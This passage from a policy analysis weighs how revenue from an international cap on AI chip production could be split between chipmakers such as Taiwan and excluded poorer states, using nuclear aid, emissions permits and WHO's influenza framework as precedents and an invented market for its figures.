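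Most of the technology poorer members received was modest, such as training, research equipment, and help with cancer treatment and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency's fund for this work aimed to raise about €90 million a year in the early 2020s, or about €600,000 for each of the roughly 150 countries the agency helps. Suppliers sold power reactors commercially, mostly to countries that could pay for them.

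The offer did not win over the states most determined to build a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1994, when its reactors gave it a way to make plutonium, the United States agreed to arrange two new reactors and yearly deliveries of fuel oil. The new reactors were never finished, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters allowed India to buy civilian technology without joining the treaty, so it obtained much of what Article IV offers while keeping its weapons.

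Most studies have not found that nuclear aid discouraged weapons programmes. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) found the same pattern in the International Atomic Energy Agency's aid when it concerned the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into fuel and recover plutonium from it.

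Countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought more help, which would produce the same correlation. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, agrees that nuclear energy programmes increase a country's technical capacity. But he argues that they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more painful, because the country depends on foreign suppliers.

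The form of payment would matter as much for chips. A fund that gave excluded states AI chips would give them the means to break the training limit, and it would have to track those chips for years. Rented time on computers in a monitored data centre would be safer, since the host could cut it off and a government that relied on it would have more to lose from cheating. Excluded states might well refuse rented time because it would make them dependent on the host.

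### Which states would be worth paying

Supporters of a cap could reply that only a few excluded states can weaken it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour concentrating AI computing, for example through export controls, because fewer governments would then have to take part in inspections. A state's cooperation therefore matters less to the others the more completely it is shut out.

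The table applies this to five states, using the World Bank's income groups as a rough measure of need.

| State | Income group | How it could weaken a cap | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | High | Host very large clusters | Depends on American chips |
| Kazakhstan | Upper middle | Host a large cluster, or sell minerals to either side | Depends on American chips and licences |
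| India | Lower middle | Build a chip industry, or lead a large group of states that refuse to sign | Its plants are generations behind |
| Bolivia | Lower middle | Refuse inspectors | Has almost no chips to hide |
| Burundi | Low | Refuse inspectors | Has almost no chips to hide |

A fund that paid states according to their capacity to defect would give money to the Emirates, one of the richest countries in the world, and very little to Burundi. Unlike either country, India would qualify by both need and capacity, because it has a billion people on low incomes and could one day make chips. But only a fund that paid by need would also give money to most of Africa.

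The earlier Shapley example, which gave excluded states 5 out of 100, assumed they could reduce the value of a cap by 30. The evidence from 2026 suggests the true figure is much lower for now, at least if the United States and China both sign. It could rise if training becomes much cheaper or chip factories spread.

Cooperation from the poorest states would still be worth something, because smugglers need only one weak border. Suppose the fund paid each of 150 excluded states $5 million a year for customs officers, registers of imported chips and access for inspectors. The total would be $750 million, less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion levy at a cap of 3 million chips. Self-interest alone would probably not justify paying most of these states much more, and the total is far below the $20 billion a year that they lose in the invented market.

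Paying states for the capacity to defect has the same drawback as paying foundries for idle lines, because it gives states a reason to acquire that capacity. A government that saw the Emirates receive money for their data centres would want data centres too. North Korea was offered reactors because it already had some, while treaty members that had never tried to make plutonium got training courses.

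## Ways to divide the money between both groups

Taiwan has the power to stop a cap. Bolivia doesn't, but its claim to compensation doesn't depend on that power. Negotiators who accepted both points would need a rule for splitting the money. In the invented market, the producers' ordinary profit and the scarcity rent together come to $160 billion a year at a cap of 4 million chips, $150 billion at 3 million and $120 billion at 2 million. Producers earned $120 billion a year before the cap. If excluded states bear 15 per cent of the buyers' loss, they lose about $15 billion, $20 billion and $24 billion at the three caps. Returning producers to their earlier profit and covering the excluded states' losses would take about $135 billion, $140 billion and $144 billion. At 2 million chips, the money falls about $24 billion short under any rule, and the rule determines who bears the shortfall.

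### Four designs on the same figures

A fund financed by a levy could first restore producers' old profit, then give excluded states whatever remained. It could instead split the levy equally between the two groups. A third design has no levy and gives excluded states all the chipmaking permits, which they sell to chipmakers. In the fourth, chipmakers keep the rent but give a tenth of their output to excluded states. The table shows producers' yearly profit after any payment and the value of what excluded states receive, in billions of dollars.

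| Design | Producers, cap of 4 million | Excluded states, cap of 4 million | Producers, cap of 3 million | Excluded states, cap of 3 million | Producers, cap of 2 million | Excluded states, cap of 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers first | 120 | 40 | 120 | 30 | 120 | 0 |
| Half the levy each | 120 | 40 | 105 | 45 | 80 | 40 |
| All permits to excluded states | 80 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 80 |
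| A tenth of the chips to excluded states | 136 | 24 | 129 | 21 | 104 | 16 |
| Needed to restore the group | 120 | 15 | 120 | 20 | 120 | 24 |

Paying producers first is the safest way to get them to sign, but excluded states then bear the whole shortfall in the years when chips are scarcest. A reserve would reduce that burden. At a cap of 4 million, the money left after paying producers exceeds the excluded states' loss by $25 billion, so one year of savings at that cap would cover their loss for one year at a cap of 2 million. The reserve would work only if the parties tightened the cap slowly and nobody took the savings for other uses.

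If the levy is split equally, producers bear the shortfall. At 2 million chips, producers end up $40 billion below their old profit, while excluded states get $16 billion more than they lost. Giving producers two thirds of the levy would work better. Both groups would then recover their losses at 4 million and 3 million chips. At 2 million, excluded states would still recover theirs, but producers would be about $27 billion short.

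Fixed shares are practical because nobody has to audit losses or argue about a baseline. But they also tie both groups' payments to the levy's revenue, which is highest at a cap of 3 million chips. Taiwan and Bolivia would each lose money if the parties tightened the cap to 2 million, so both might lobby against the change.

### Permits that excluded states sell to chipmakers

Suppose the parties to a permit system set a yearly cap of 3 million accelerators, and an international agency issues one permit for each. The agency gives the permits free to the governments of excluded states. Bolivia's government auctions its permits, and Nvidia buys them. When TSMC packages a finished accelerator, an inspector cancels one permit. If Nvidia paid $30,000 for the permit and sells the chip for $70,000, it is left with $40,000, the chip's price before the cap.

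The rent then passes from an American cloud company through Nvidia to Bolivia's treasury, without a levy or an international budget. Whoever holds the scarce right receives the rent, as Japan's carmakers did when Japan gave them its export quotas.

Climate policy has an older version of this idea. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi argued that everyone has an equal right to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions. Countries that used more than their share would pay those that used less. On the same principle, 3 million chip permits would be divided at about one for every 2,700 people. Bolivia would get about 4,400 permits and the United States about 126,000, so Nvidia would have to buy most of its permits abroad.

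Governments never adopted equal shares for emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol based most rich countries' limits on their 1990 emissions, but let them trade allowances. Ukraine, whose industry had shrunk since 1990, sold spare allowances to Japan in 2009. Prosecutors later accused Ukraine's former prime minister, Yulia Tymoshenko, of spending the proceeds on pensions instead of environmental projects. States can evidently sell such rights across borders, but a sale gives outsiders little control over how the seller spends the money.

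The price of a permit depends on who is bidding. The $30,000 above applies if chipmakers keep their old margin. Several rival chipmakers with factories built for 6 million chips would bid more, up to $50,000, because any profit is better than an idle production line. A designer with no rivals would bid less. Each extra sale lowers the price of all its other chips, so it would make only 4 million even without a cap. At a cap of 4 million, it would therefore pay nothing for one more permit. At a cap of 3 million, one more chip would add $20,000 to its profit, so states competing to sell to it could get at most $20,000 per permit. The table gives the excluded states' total income in each case, in billions of dollars.

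| Who bids for the permits | Cap of 4 million | Cap of 3 million | Cap of 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chipmakers who bid away all their profit | 160 | 150 | 120 |
| Chipmakers who keep their old margin | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| One designer with no rivals | 0 | 60 | 80 |

The economist Kala Krishna found a similar effect when a government auctions licences to import a limited quantity of a good. *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (Krishna 1990) shows that the auction never raises any money when the seller is a foreign monopolist who can charge a different price in each market, because the monopolist raises its price until the licences are worth nothing. An earlier paper with the same main title (Krishna 1988) finds that with a few competing foreign producers, licence sales raise revenue only when the quota is quite restrictive.

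A right to buy chips would therefore do little for Bolivia, because Nvidia could charge $70,000 and make the right worthless. A right to make chips is stronger, since Nvidia cannot sell anything without one. But Bolivia would have few bidders besides Nvidia, and the price would probably be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. Excluded states could get more by selling their permits through one auction with a minimum price. Nvidia might also buy more permits than it needed, to keep them from AMD.

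Krishna's work also suggests a remedy, which is for the government to give producers part of the licence revenue. Krishna found that they then have less reason to raise their prices, and the revenue reappears. For chips, the agency could give producers some of the permits. In the invented market, 2 million permits restore their old profit at every cap, because each cut of a million chips costs them $20 billion and raises the value of each permit by $10,000. Excluded states would get the rest, which is 2 million permits at a cap of 4 million, 1 million at a cap of 3 million, and none at 2 million. Both groups would receive exactly what the producers-first fund would pay them. The number of permits for producers stays at 2 million because the example assumes straight-line demand, and a real agreement would have to adjust it.

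Permits would still be subject to politics. Washington or Beijing could block the annual cap, and the American government could tax Nvidia's permit purchases or forbid the company to buy from governments Washington dislikes.

### Chips instead of cash

Giving excluded states a tenth of the chips costs producers less than the other designs, except at a cap of 2 million, where only the producers-first fund costs them less. At caps of 4 million and 3 million, producers still earn more than before the cap because they keep the rent on the other nine tenths. At 2 million, both groups fall short, producers by $16 billion and excluded states by $8 billion.

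These figures value a reserved chip at its market price, which is right only if the recipient may resell it or rent it out. If excluded states had to use the chips themselves, the chips could be worth much less to them. In the version of the example where these states are the buyers who can pay least, none of them values a chip above $49,000. The 300,000 chips reserved at a cap of 3 million would then be worth about $14 billion to them instead of $21 billion. A government that wanted its own AI industry might still prefer the chips to cash.

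A tenth would also fall well short of restoring access. Excluded states bought 900,000 chips a year before the cap, which is 22.5 per cent of output at a cap of 4 million, 30 per cent at 3 million and 45 per cent at 2 million.

### What the influenza framework has delivered

Vaccine makers already have an arrangement of this kind with the World Health Organization (WHO) under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses with a network of laboratories, and a company that wants the samples signs a binding contract to give something in return. Under WHO's model contract, *SMTA 2*, vaccine makers choose at least two commitments from a list. One option is to donate at least 10 per cent of their output during a pandemic. Another is to reserve 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* (Hampton,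 Eccleston-Turner and colleagues, 2023).

WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* reports that 15 contracts with makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs promise about four times as much vaccine as was available in the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total promised at about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine output, plus 250,000 diagnostic kits.

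Companies have not had to deliver any of this vaccine, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011 and the framework did not cover COVID-19. Hampton and colleagues call the framework untested. They expect that rich countries might restrict exports when the vaccine is most needed, and doubt that WHO has much bargaining power. They also criticise the framework for being vague about how WHO would distribute the doses.

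Cash is the part of the framework's bargain that poorer countries have actually received. Manufacturers that use the laboratory network make a yearly payment based on their sales of seasonal flu vaccine, and most of them pay although they are not obliged to, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*. WHO has collected $350 million and supported 86 countries. In Bolivia, laboratory chief Nelly Mendoza Loayza credits the framework with better testing and staff training, though her praise comes from WHO's own anniversary page. The $350 million is about a sixtieth of the value of one year's reserved chips in the invented market.

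Reserved chips would face a similar danger from export restrictions, since most would leave Taiwan and contain American designs. But deliveries would fall due in the first year of the cap rather than in an emergency, and inspectors would already be counting the chips, so excluded states would find out quickly if a producer had broken its promise.

WHO's members have since tried to extend the arrangement to other diseases. Their Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 sets a target of 20 per cent of output, half donated and half sold at affordable prices, Think Global Health reports. If the same terms applied to chips under a cap of 3 million, with the affordable half sold at the old price of $40,000, producers would give up $30 billion a year and earn $120 billion, the same as before the cap. Under a cap of 2 million, they would earn $96 billion.

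The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in operation because governments put off deciding the details of how countries would exchange virus samples for vaccines. Lower-income countries want firm guarantees that they will get vaccines if they share samples, while richer ones want the data to move quickly to researchers, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). The members aim to finish by May 2027, after three more planned rounds of talks (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)). The poorer countries in those talks can withhold virus samples, but most excluded states have nothing similar to withhold from chipmakers.

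### Supervised computing time

If 150 states shared 300,000 reserved chips equally, each would get 2,000. That is enough for six training runs at once, each passing the 2025 draft's limit within three months. Dennis and colleagues also warn that more developers near the frontier could increase the pressure to skimp on safety testing.

Supervised computing time is the safer alternative. Dennis and colleagues suggest a shared pool like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund. Users would reach it over the internet, and the operator could classify their workloads to check that nobody was training a dangerous model. Controls built into the chips might enforce the limits more strictly, but they still need much more research.

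Recipients would still depend on whoever ran the pool, and Dennis and colleagues point out that a state in that position could threaten to cut them off over an unrelated policy. An international operator would be less likely to do this than Washington. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes a single agency to check safeguards and promote access to AI, and such an agency could run the pool. It would still need American chips and a host country, so the US or host government could interfere.

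Dennis and colleagues report that only 37 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023, so cash would probably do more for Burundi.

### If Washington compensates Nvidia itself

The fund's shortfall at a tight cap would shrink if the US government compensated Nvidia from its own tax revenue. Among the chipmaking states, the fund would then have to compensate only Taiwan and South Korea, which would take $16 billion at a cap of 4 million chips, $24 billion at 3 million and $32 billion at 2 million. That would leave $64 billion, $66 billion and $48 billion for excluded states, more than they lose at each of these caps. The fund could fully compensate all these states at caps as low as about 1.35 million chips, rather than 2.65 million.

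Permits could divide the money between both groups without a fund. Giving Taiwan and South Korea 800,000 permits would cover their losses at a cap of 3 million and at the other two caps, and excluded states would get the rest.

Washington would have to accept large losses for Nvidia and American chip buyers. At a cap of 2 million, Nvidia's profit would fall from $72 billion to $24 billion, and American buyers would pay about $57 billion of the levy if they bought 71 per cent of the chips. The parties could let Washington keep some of the levy on its own buyers, but this would reduce the other states' payments by the same amount.

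The example also leaves out the Netherlands, Japan and China, and Beijing would be unlikely to approve a budget that paid Taiwan but not China.

### Payments that end and claims that last

Producers can adapt to a cap by making other chips, so a payment meant to replace lost profit should shrink as they adapt. Excluded states lose out every year that the cap keeps chip prices high. A fund could therefore pay mostly producers at first and mostly excluded states later.

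Suppose the parties cut the cap in stages and repay a smaller part of the producers' loss each year. The amounts are again in billions of dollars.

| Year | Cap (millions of chips) | Levy yield | Share of producers' loss repaid | Paid to producers | Left for excluded states | Excluded states' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80 | 100% | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 80% | 32 | 48 | 15 |
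| 3 | 3 | 90 | 60% | 36 | 54 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 90 | 40% | 24 | 66 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 | 80 | 20% | 16 | 64 | 24 |
| 6 | 2 | 80 | 0% | 0 | 80 | 24 |

Under this schedule, excluded states recover their loss every year, even at 2 million chips. The schedule would also discourage firms from building factories just to be paid for leaving them idle. If payments for the idle $2 billion line in the earlier example fell in the same steps as in the table, the line would earn $1.5 billion in total and lose money.

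The schedule relies on producers finding $80 billion a year of other profit by the sixth year. Foundries and memory makers might replace part of their share, but a designer that earns far more from accelerators than from its other products would find this harder. If producers hadn't found the other profit by then, their payments would run out just as the profit on an extra chip outside the cap peaked at $60,000. Turkey lifted its poppy ban after three years, when few farmers had found other income.

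The fund could reduce payments as firms adapted, but then a foundry that left its lines idle would keep its payment while one that converted them would lose it. A fixed timetable with periodic reviews avoids most of this problem. WHO reviews its influenza contracts with manufacturers at least every four years and renegotiates them when circumstances have changed. Each review of a chip fund, however, would let Taiwan threaten again to leave the cap, while Bolivia would have little to bargain with. Bolivia's payments would be safer as a permanent share of the permits, which no review could reduce without its consent.
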